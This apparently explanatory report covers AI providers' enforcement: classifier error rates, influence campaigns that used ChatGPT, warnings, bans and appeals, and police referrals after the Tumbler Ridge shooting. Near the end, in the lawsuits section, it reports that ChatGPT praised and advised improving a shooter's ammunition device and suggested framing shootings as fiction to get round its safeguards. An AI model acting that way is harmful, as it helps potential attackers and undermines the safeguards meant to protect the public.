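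| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 0.01% |
| After the classifier | 9,500 | about 500,000 | 1.9% |
| After human review | 8,550 | about 5,000 | 63% |

The classifier catches 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 malicious accounts, but it also flags 0.005 × 99,990,000, or about 500,000, innocent ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts are malicious, even though the classifier classifies more than 99% of all accounts correctly. If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, it would ban about 53 innocent users for each malicious one.

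Human review removes almost all of the false flags, but about 5,000 of the roughly 13,550 confirmed cases are innocent users, so more than a third of the bans would be mistakes. Review also clears 950 malicious accounts, and the classifier had already missed another 500. At five minutes per account, the review would take about 42,000 hours, which is more than twenty people working full-time for a year.

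A provider could ask a second reviewer to check each confirmed case. If that reviewer had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, about 50 innocent users would remain among the confirmed cases, but the number of malicious accounts caught would fall to about 7,700. In practice the two reviewers would make some of the same mistakes, because a conversation that misled one may well mislead the other. New evidence, such as a reply from the user or a check with the supposed client, would help more than a second reading of the same text.

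Narrowing the group before screening it also helps. If investigators began with a million accounts that included all 10,000 malicious ones, the same classifier would flag about 5,000 innocent accounts, and roughly two-thirds of its flags would be right. But the signals used to narrow the group need to be good predictors of malicious use. For example, a provider that started with everyone who writes in Russian would mostly select innocent people.

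The example assumes that 0.5% of innocent accounts are flagged. If the rate applied to each conversation instead, and errors were independent, an innocent user with 100 conversations would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that publishes an error rate should therefore state whether the rate is per message, conversation or account.

Automatic action makes most sense when a mistake does little harm and the user can easily undo it. A wrongly blocked answer is annoying, but the user can rephrase the question. Someone whose account is wrongly closed can lose their files and have their work interrupted, so the provider should have a person examine the evidence first and offer an appeal. One exception is an exact match with a known image of child sexual abuse, because the error rate is far lower than in the example. An urgent threat may also justify a temporary suspension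 while someone checks it.

### The Russian "think tank" of August 2026

OpenAI's investigations of influence campaigns can depend heavily on evidence from outside the platform. In August, Russian accounts promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI started with AI-generated social media posts and found the wider operation from there.

Investigators could see operators using ChatGPT in Russian to request comments, mostly in English, for X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. The operators told the model to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

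The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, so the investigators had to examine them separately. They sampled 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another text referred to Germany's "traffic-light" coalition as the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggested that the text was a machine translation.

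This evidence supports the finding of deception better than the prompts alone, since many legitimate organisations use ChatGPT to write promotional posts. It does not establish who ran the whole operation. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine their relationship with the operators in Russia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute disputed *Le Monde*'s reporting on the case but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was the institute's partner.

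Typical posts received few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. At that level, content appears on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences. Category four involves mainstream media coverage, and category five involves amplification by prominent people.

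### The Russian and Iranian accounts of October 2026

On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more campaigns, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators behind Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them generate campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). However, they did produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

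The reports described a research centre in Latin America that the operators apparently controlled through an invented person. Its local employees seem to have believed the work was genuine. The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of it targeted politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

The operators also claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report such an event at one school, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish report about the event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

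This reaction helps explain why OpenAI put the operation in category five, its highest rating so far. The rating reflects how far one story travelled and does not mean many people believed it. The press reports confirm the event and the politician's response, but the claim that a fake email caused the event came from the operators. They had reason to exaggerate to their superior, and OpenAI found they had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with.

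The Iranian accounts used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. On their own, these requests would be normal for a journalist working in a second language. The deception became clear from the seven false identities and where their work appeared. Antoniuk reported that investigators found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though that figure does not measure how many people read the articles.

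OpenAI rated the articles as category four and the operators' social media comments, which attracted little attention, as category two. Across the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real news outlets also tended to spread further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

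Closing the ChatGPT accounts did not remove what the operators had already published. NPR reported that Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that had run at least 21 of the articles, took down the invented journalists' author pages. One of these journalists still had posts online in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without staff review.

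## Warnings, suspensions, bans and appeals

Closing an account is the most severe penalty a provider can impose on a person on its own, and most violations call for a milder one. When choosing a penalty, OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company more discretion, stating that after a violation it "may take enforcement actions such as warning, suspending, or terminating" access.

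### Blocked answers and ended chats

Blocking a single answer is the least severe measure for the user. It fits cases where the answer itself is dangerous, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, because the provider doesn't have to decide anything about the person who asked. OpenAI suggests that users contact support if they think ChatGPT blocked a prompt by mistake.

An older Anthropic policy, archived by ConductAtlas, let the company "block or modify" outputs when an input broke the rules. A modified answer can do more damage than a refusal because the user may rely on it without knowing it was changed. For example, a programmer may build on altered program code. A provider that modifies an answer should therefore tell the user.

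Ending a conversation is appropriate when the whole exchange has gone wrong and another refusal would only prolong it. The user loses only the ability to continue that chat. Anthropic introduced this measure for the sake of its models, whereas OpenAI is adopting it to prevent violence.

Under a plan OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Parents with linked accounts already get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on alerts for pauses. On 9 December, OpenAI described in-chat warnings and temporary pauses as ways to intervene earlier.

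These measures can affect people who have no wish to hurt anyone. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep returning to unwanted thoughts of harming someone they love. An automated system may classify this as fixation, and a chat that closes without explanation, which would only annoy a crime novelist, could confirm the person's worst fear. OpenAI could reduce the harm by pointing users to help before it ends a chat and having a person read the conversations before it pauses an account.

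### Warnings, limits and suspensions

A warning has no immediate penalty, but it goes on the user's record. Warnings suit careless violations that the user can easily stop. OpenAI sometimes sets a deadline for fixing the problem and may close the account if the user misses it. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends the warnings. Human reviewers typically confirmed the individual violations that could lead to closure.

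Anthropic warns individuals when it believes their prompts break its policy. For businesses that use its API, it bases warnings on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account. A tutoring company with 50,000 pupils might therefore receive a warning because of a handful of pupils, and would need its own logs to identify them.

Throttling means slowing an account down or capping its requests. A cap of one hundred messages a day severely limits a spammer who needs ten thousand, while an ordinary user may not notice it. Throttling does not stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

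A pause lasts hours or days and gives a reviewer time to read the case. A longer suspension fits a confirmed violation that takes time to fix, such as an app for children that lacks age checks. The same suspension affects some users much more than others. A student may switch to another chatbot for two weeks, but a translator who keeps client glossaries in the account could miss a deadline.

OpenAI also uses graduated penalties for people who try to obtain child sexual abuse material. Its November announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, describes measures that interrupt these attempts and direct people towards help. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, users first receive a warning, then may be suspended, and are permanently removed for repeated violations. A warning can reach someone who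 has not yet obtained any material, though it may seem lenient for conduct this serious. OpenAI's 2024 report treated uploading such material as an egregious violation that leads to termination.

### Bans, wider accounts and whole organisations

A permanent ban fits serious harm with clear intent, or repeated violations after warnings. The user loses saved conversations, custom tools and any work that depends on them. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete the account, but it may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a "zero-tolerance policy" for violence. The company aims to revoke access immediately, may ban the person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones.

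Google may respond to repeated violations of its generative AI policy by restricting a person's use of its AI products "and/or your Google account". For many people, that account holds their email, family photos and documents, and lets them sign in to other companies' websites. Restricting all of it makes sense for a fraudster who wrote phishing messages with Gemini and sent them from Gmail, but is hard to justify for someone who kept asking Gemini for erotica, because taking away their email protects nobody.

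A provider can also cut off an entire organisation. Anthropic may put an organisation on hold because of "unusual activity" even when a member's own account is in good standing. The member sees the hold at login and can request a review. Cutting off the whole organisation makes sense when it organised the misuse, or when its credentials were stolen and the provider cannot tell its requests from the thief's. If a single employee broke the rules, suspending that employee protects the public just as well and lets colleagues keep working.

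### Matching the penalty to the violation

A provider could write down in advance how it chooses between these sanctions. The table below is illustrative and does not reproduce any company's policy. Only violations that a reviewer has confirmed in the past twelve months count.

| Possible harm | Evidence of intent | First violation | Second violation | Third violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: annoyance, or a cost to the provider | Weak | Explanation of the rule | Warning | Throttling |
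| Minor | Strong | Warning | Throttling | 30-day suspension |
| Serious: loss of money, privacy, reputation or work | Weak | Warning | Pause until the user has answered a reviewer | 30-day suspension |
| Serious | Strong | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Grave: death, severe injury or child sexual abuse | Weak | Pause until a reviewer has read the case | Pause until a reviewer has read the case | Suspension until the user shows a legitimate purpose |
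| Grave | Strong | Ban on all the user's accounts | Ban on all the user's accounts | Ban on all the user's accounts |

The manager who rejected two hundred job applicants without reading their applications did serious harm, because people lost a chance of work, but nothing suggests malice. If the manager has a clean record, they get a warning that explains the need for human review. Doing the same thing the next month would lead to a pause.

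The bug hunter who went beyond a company's online shop and probed its payroll system has already had one warning this year, for probing another excluded server. The possible harm is serious but the evidence of intent is still weak, so the provider pauses the account and asks whether the hunter had private permission to test the payroll system. If the hunter produces an email from the system's owner granting it, there was no violation, and the provider should restore the account and clear the record.

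The extortionist asks Claude to write a ransom demand that quotes stolen customer records. This is strong evidence of intent to cause serious harm, so the table gives a ban for a first violation. If the extortionist had written the demand without Claude, the remaining evidence would have been weak and the penalty would have been only a warning. A table like this makes decisions more consistent, but careful criminals will still receive lighter penalties than careless ones.

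Publishing the table might also help people plan their violations, since it shows how many they can commit before they are banned. The risk is small where it matters most, because the table allows no second chance for serious or grave harm when intent is clear.

### When a ban deters

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), modelled offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the probability of suffering it. For someone who simply opens another account after a ban, the penalty is the price of getting back in:

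Expected profit per account = gain − (probability of a ban × cost of re-entry)

Suppose a fraudster earns $50 from each account and pays $20 for a new one. Even if the provider bans every account, the fraudster makes $30 each time and carries on. If a new account costs $60, the fraudster loses $10 on each one and no longer has a financial reason to continue.

At the higher cost of $60, the fraudster loses money only if the provider bans more than five accounts in six. If it bans half, the expected profit is $50 − (0.5 × $60) = $20. At the lower cost of $20, the fraudster profits even if the provider bans every account.

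A provider that can't make new accounts expensive can still make them unprofitable by detecting fraud faster. If the fraudster earns the $50 evenly over ten days, a ban after three days limits earnings to $15, less than the $20 cost of a replacement account. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought the likelihood of punishment mattered more than its severity.

Identity checks, phone verification and searches for linked accounts make it harder for banned users to return, but honest newcomers also face the first two. Bans also hurt people unequally, since a loyal customer may lose years of saved work while a professional fraudster loses a $20 login. Harsher bans therefore do the most harm to the people who least need deterring. The deterrence model is of little use for someone who acts from rage, or for an operator whose government pays for the accounts.

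### Evidence from social media

Researchers have tested warnings and bans on social media, where they can see what people post afterwards. In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues studied more than 4,000 Twitter users who had posted hateful language and followed someone whom Twitter had just suspended. They randomly assigned each user to receive either no warning or one of several public warnings that the user could be suspended next. Over the following week, a warning reduced the share of hateful tweets by up to 10%, and the most politely worded versions may have reduced it by 15% to 20%. The effect had faded within a month.

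*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) tested a message in which Twitter asked a random group of users to reconsider tweets that seemed offensive before posting them. The group went on to post 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who saw no message. These results suggest that OpenAI's in-chat warnings could change some people's behaviour, but only modestly. A warning from the company that controls the account may have more effect than one from a stranger.

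The evidence that bans reduce abuse is stronger for the platform that imposes them than for the internet as a whole. In 2015 Reddit closed several abusive forums, including r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) compared the forums' members with similar users elsewhere on the site. More members left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Reddit left most members' accounts open, so the result is more about closing forums than banning individuals.

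Ali and colleagues (2021) studied people who moved to Gab, a loosely moderated network, after Twitter or Reddit had suspended them. On Gab they became more active and more toxic, though their potential audience shrank. AI users who switch providers don't suffer that loss, since a fraudster, for example, needs a capable model rather than followers. A ban by one AI company may therefore achieve less than a ban by a large social network.

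### The Antigravity suspensions

In February 2026, Google suspended many customers from Antigravity, its platform for programming with AI agents. They had connected Antigravity to OpenClaw, a popular free program that runs agents on a user's own computer. OpenClaw's plugin let them log in through Antigravity and use Gemini at a subsidised price. According to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*, Google said this breached its terms because it used Antigravity's infrastructure to power unauthorised products.

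Subscribers to AI Ultra, a premium Google plan, reported error messages and restricted accounts. Some also reported temporary disruption to Gmail and Workspace, Google's office software. Their reports do not establish whether Google restricted those services deliberately or by accident.

Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind replied that the surge in traffic had degraded the service and that Google was putting legitimate users first. Google offered people who hadn't known they were breaking the rules a limited way to regain access, and said a shortage of capacity was the reason for the limits. Anthropic had already placed similar restrictions on third-party logins.

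Google had a fair complaint, since it was subsidising use of its product and other paying customers were getting slower service. But its systems had flagged the traffic as malicious, and someone who runs a personal email assistant through the wrong login breaches the contract without intending harm. In the table above, the response to a first violation with minor harm and weak evidence of intent is to explain the rule. The strain on the servers could justify blocking the plugin immediately for everyone, but not making customers who had made an honest mistake wait for their accounts.

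The case also shows why the scope of a penalty matters. If a restriction on a programming tool interrupts a customer's email, even briefly, they may be unable to receive the notice or send an appeal.

### What a fair appeal needs

To challenge a penalty, a user first needs to be notified of it at an address they can still open. The notice should name the rule, the conversation or date, and the length of the penalty. A person who did not make the original decision but has the power to reverse it should then review the appeal, and the user should get an answer by a fixed date. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each offer part of this process.

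| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A restricted-account screen at login | A message in the product, an email or both | Usually an email |
| Reasons | General grounds for bans; no promise to explain each one | No promise of details | "May" give details and reasons |
| Human decision | The Safeguards team can investigate | Human review before a penalty; none specified for appeals | Staff review appeals, according to the 2024 EU report |
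| Deadline for an answer | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The lack of deadlines for answering appeals matters because a late answer can be of little use. Anthropic warned on its appeals page that replies were taking longer than normal. Someone who runs a business on Claude needs to know whether that means two days or two months. A provider could promise an answer within a week and, if it misses that deadline, restore access with a low limit unless the suspected harm is grave.

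Providers have one good reason to withhold details. If Anthropic told an extortionist which combination of requests had exposed the scheme, the extortionist would avoid that combination next time. The notice can still identify the rule and the conversation without describing the classifier. Explaining a decision may also prevent further violations. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. The study was observational, and moderators who explain removals may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

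At Meta, machines can handle both the ban and the appeal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. The business had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for fraud in March. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

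Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that older tools had banned the five accounts raised by the *New York Times*. Even if Meta's figures are right, they describe the first decision, not the appeal. A person who hears the appeal can consider evidence that the first system never had. For example, Meta deleted Athenia Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken them over.

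In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain and bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* confirms that its users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" in these ways. Anthropic reports under the Act only for the features of Claude.ai that it considers within scope. Someone banned over a private conversation may therefore have weaker rights than someone who loses a public Instagram page.

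### What companies disclose

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals. The table combines the company's latest page with its *Platform Security* (2025) and its figures for late 2025. The percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
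| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. Bans roughly doubled in the next six months and rose almost eightfold in the six months after that. Anthropic's page does not explain the increase. More people were using Claude, but the company may also be counting more kinds of ban. Its 2025 page described enforcement of the usage policy alone, while the 2026 page adds the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The totals also count accounts rather than people, and one spammer may have opened thousands of accounts.

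The 42,000 reversals leave out some of Anthropic's mistakes. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal. Some innocent users will have given up and opened an account elsewhere, and reviewers will have wrongly rejected some appeals. But the 11% success rate can't be applied to all 11.4 million bans, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. To estimate the true error rate, Anthropic could have independent reviewers check a random sample of bans, including unappealed ones.

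The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or handled appeals more generously. Either way, tens of thousands of people got their accounts back because they could appeal. Reviewing 398,000 appeals at ten minutes each would take about 66,000 hours, roughly what 70 people would work full-time in half a year. A company of Anthropic's size can afford that.

OpenAI's public figures are harder to use. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for child-safety reports and government requests for data, but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate spreadsheets on its moderation in the EU. According to their cover letter, they count warnings as suspensions, and one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. The suspension figures are therefore higher than the number of people who lost access.

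Disclosure was even poorer in 2023, when the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scored ten leading developers. Klyman reported that only three disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. The December 2025 index scored thirteen companies on 100 questions about their models and practices. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though many of the questions and some of the companies had changed. Companies' disclosures were among the weakest on how models are used after release, which is when enforcement takes place.

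OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It will describe how the company detects and responds to violence and how well its safeguards work. Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that OpenAI has not committed to reporting how many bans it issues, how many chats it ends automatically, or how often its age prediction is wrong.

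## Reporting users to the police

A ban removes someone from one company's product but does not stop an attack they are planning. The provider may be the only organisation that has seen signs of the plan, and it has to decide whether to tell the police. US law requires providers to report the sexual exploitation of children and permits them to disclose messages in an emergency. It leaves most decisions about threats of violence to the companies.

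### The duty to report child sexual abuse

Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. Providers must also preserve the contents of each report for a year, which gives investigators time to ask for them.

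The law does not require a provider to search for this material. A company that scans every upload will report far more than one that waits for complaints, so a high number of reports can reflect the company's effort as well as the amount of abuse.

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The number of users involved is probably lower. In its child-safety report for early 2025, OpenAI said that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. A report may identify the user and the child and include the material itself. NCMEC reviews each report and passes it to a law enforcement agency.

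Reporting an image of child sexual abuse takes less judgement than reporting a threat. Possessing such an image is usually a crime in itself, so a reviewer mainly has to decide what the file shows, whereas a reviewer who reads a threat has to predict what its writer will do.

### Disclosure in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing the contents. In an emergency, a provider may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception permits disclosure but does not require it.

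If a user tells a chatbot that he has loaded a gun and is driving to his brother's house, the provider can call the police and read them the conversation because a life may be in danger. A threat to publish stolen customer records normally endangers nobody's life, so to disclose an extortionist's conversation, the provider would need a different exception, such as the user's consent, which it might claim to have through its terms.

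Police can also request a user's data before an AI company reports the user. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments, 146 other requests for the content of conversations, and 620 for data such as account details.

It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services such as email, where one person writes to another. In December 2026 a federal judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If the Act does not apply, a provider needs no exception from it, and the limits on disclosure come from the provider's own privacy policy and other laws. But the child-abuse reporting law defines providers by the same categories of service, so a broad ruling that chatbots fall outside those categories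 could also weaken the reporting duty.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The judge was dealing with lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived there. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), human reviewers then examined the account to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

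OpenAI's decision not to refer the account to police seems to have been a close one. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the victims' lawyers allege that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended a referral, and that company leaders vetoed it. The plaintiffs say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, which leaves open whether someone else overruled the safety team.

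After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company did not discover the second account until after the authorities published her name.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. CP24 reported that the authorities had dealt with her several times before and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once.

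OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Its executives met Canadian ministers on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, and that the account it had banned in June would now meet them. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

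According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. Nothing in the letter suggests that staff reviewed earlier bans under the revised criteria. A provider that lowers its threshold could reassess its most serious recent cases. In this case, a second review might have led to a referral while Van Rootselaar was still alive.

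### Canada's response

Canadian law did not require OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. The federal privacy statute lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, as long as it promptly gives written notice to the person the information is about. A proposed Online Harms Act, which was mainly about social media, had lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

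The federal government therefore first sought promises. O'Leary committed OpenAI to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, improving its detection of returning offenders and periodically reassessing the thresholds of its automated systems. ChatGPT would also direct distressed users to local helplines. These promises, particularly the one on returning offenders, could have helped in a case like this one, but the letter sets no deadlines and no penalty for breaking them.

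A law that turned these promises into duties would need to define what a company must know before it has to report a user. If an automated flag were enough, police would receive large numbers of conversations that no person had read. If the duty began when a trained reviewer found a credible threat, companies would have to report far fewer users, and a court could later examine the reviewer's reasons.

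### The old and new tests

The table compares OpenAI's earlier test with the one it uses now. It draws on O'Leary's letter, the company blog post that CP24 quoted after the shooting, and OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety.

| Question | Earlier test | Current test |
|---|---|---|
| What must reviewers find? | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, with "credible and imminent planning" | An "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others |
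| Must the user discuss a target, means and timing? | Not stated, though "planning" suggests some of these | No |
| Who judges hard cases? | A small team trained on the usage policies | Trained reviewers, with help from mental health and behavioural experts |
| What happens if the case meets the test? | OpenAI "may" refer it | OpenAI notifies the police |

OpenAI decided that Van Rootselaar's account did not meet its earlier test for referral to the police. If the plaintiffs are right about the "attack planning" label, the system had detected something like a plan, and the disagreement was over whether it was credible and imminent. OpenAI says it would refer the account under its current test, presumably because reviewers no longer need a stated target or date.

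But both tests contain the word "imminent". The February shooting came more than seven months after the June ban, so it was not imminent then in the ordinary sense. Either OpenAI now reads the word loosely, or the June conversations contained signs of something more urgent than its reviewers recognised at the time. Users and other companies that want to copy the test cannot tell which from its published wording.

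A better test might be how serious the possible harm is and whether the police could learn something that the provider cannot. OpenAI could see Van Rootselaar's conversations but not a police file. If any of Van Rootselaar's apprehensions under the Mental Health Act came before June 2025, an officer could have considered them alongside the conversations. Providers therefore have a good reason to refer a case before the evidence in the chat is complete.

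A referral might not have saved anyone. Officers might have visited, found no grounds to detain her and left. British Columbia's lawyers say that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy", which is plausible, but they will have to prove it.

### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026. Another 30 plaintiffs joined them in early September, which brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs included teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

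The province announced in July that it would sue OpenAI, and said on 21 September that it had filed its case. It accuses the company of negligence for not telling the police and of presenting ChatGPT as safe when its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that any proceeds would support the community, including the construction of a new school.

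All these cases are in federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In September the company asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company said that the witnesses and records are in the province and that the shooting raises questions about its police, schools, mental health care and gun laws. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, replied that it was in the United States that OpenAI decided not to report to the police.

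Wherever the trial takes place, the plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their losses. The duty is hard to establish because, under the ordinary rule in both American and Canadian law, people have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, even if a warning would take little effort. OpenAI can therefore argue that it had no duty to warn, so the plaintiffs need a recognised exception, such as a special relationship between the company and its user.

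The plaintiffs also have an argument that does not depend on OpenAI's failure to alert the police. If ChatGPT itself gave dangerous help, they can argue that OpenAI caused harm through its own conduct. Jay Edelson, one of their lawyers, describes ChatGPT as "helping plan murders". The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that the chatbot had suggested describing mass shootings as fictional to get round its safeguards.

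The conversations are the best evidence on both arguments. OpenAI refused to give them to the provincial government and asked the court to keep them sealed, citing the Stored Communications Act, British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request, which the province had opposed. According to The Canadian Press, she noted that much of the material was already public and that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy.

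Corley ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December. She let the parties propose redactions of "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons, since publishing it could help future attackers. But she refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

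### The duty of psychotherapists

The best-known exception to the ordinary rule comes from a killing in California in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They asked the campus police to detain him, but the officers released him when he seemed rational and promised to avoid her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

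In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person they can reasonably identify if they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 American states that now impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that only permit therapists to disclose the danger. In California, a therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the potential victim and the police.

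Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argued for a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. A therapist has to break strict confidentiality to warn a victim, whereas AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality. The companies already have systems that flag dangerous conversations, and in the Tumbler Ridge case people had read the flagged material. A court could ask whether those people acted reasonably without deciding whether a language model is a defective product.

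The comparison with therapists is weaker when it comes to predicting violence. Therapists predict violence poorly even though they know the patient, can ask questions and have professional training. A reviewer at an AI company may see only a few pages of text from someone they have never met. Many users who talk about violence also don't name a target. Fortune (2026) pointed out that courts would have to decide how specific a threat must be and whom the company should warn. A company that had to warn "anyone at a school" could hardly do so without involving the police.

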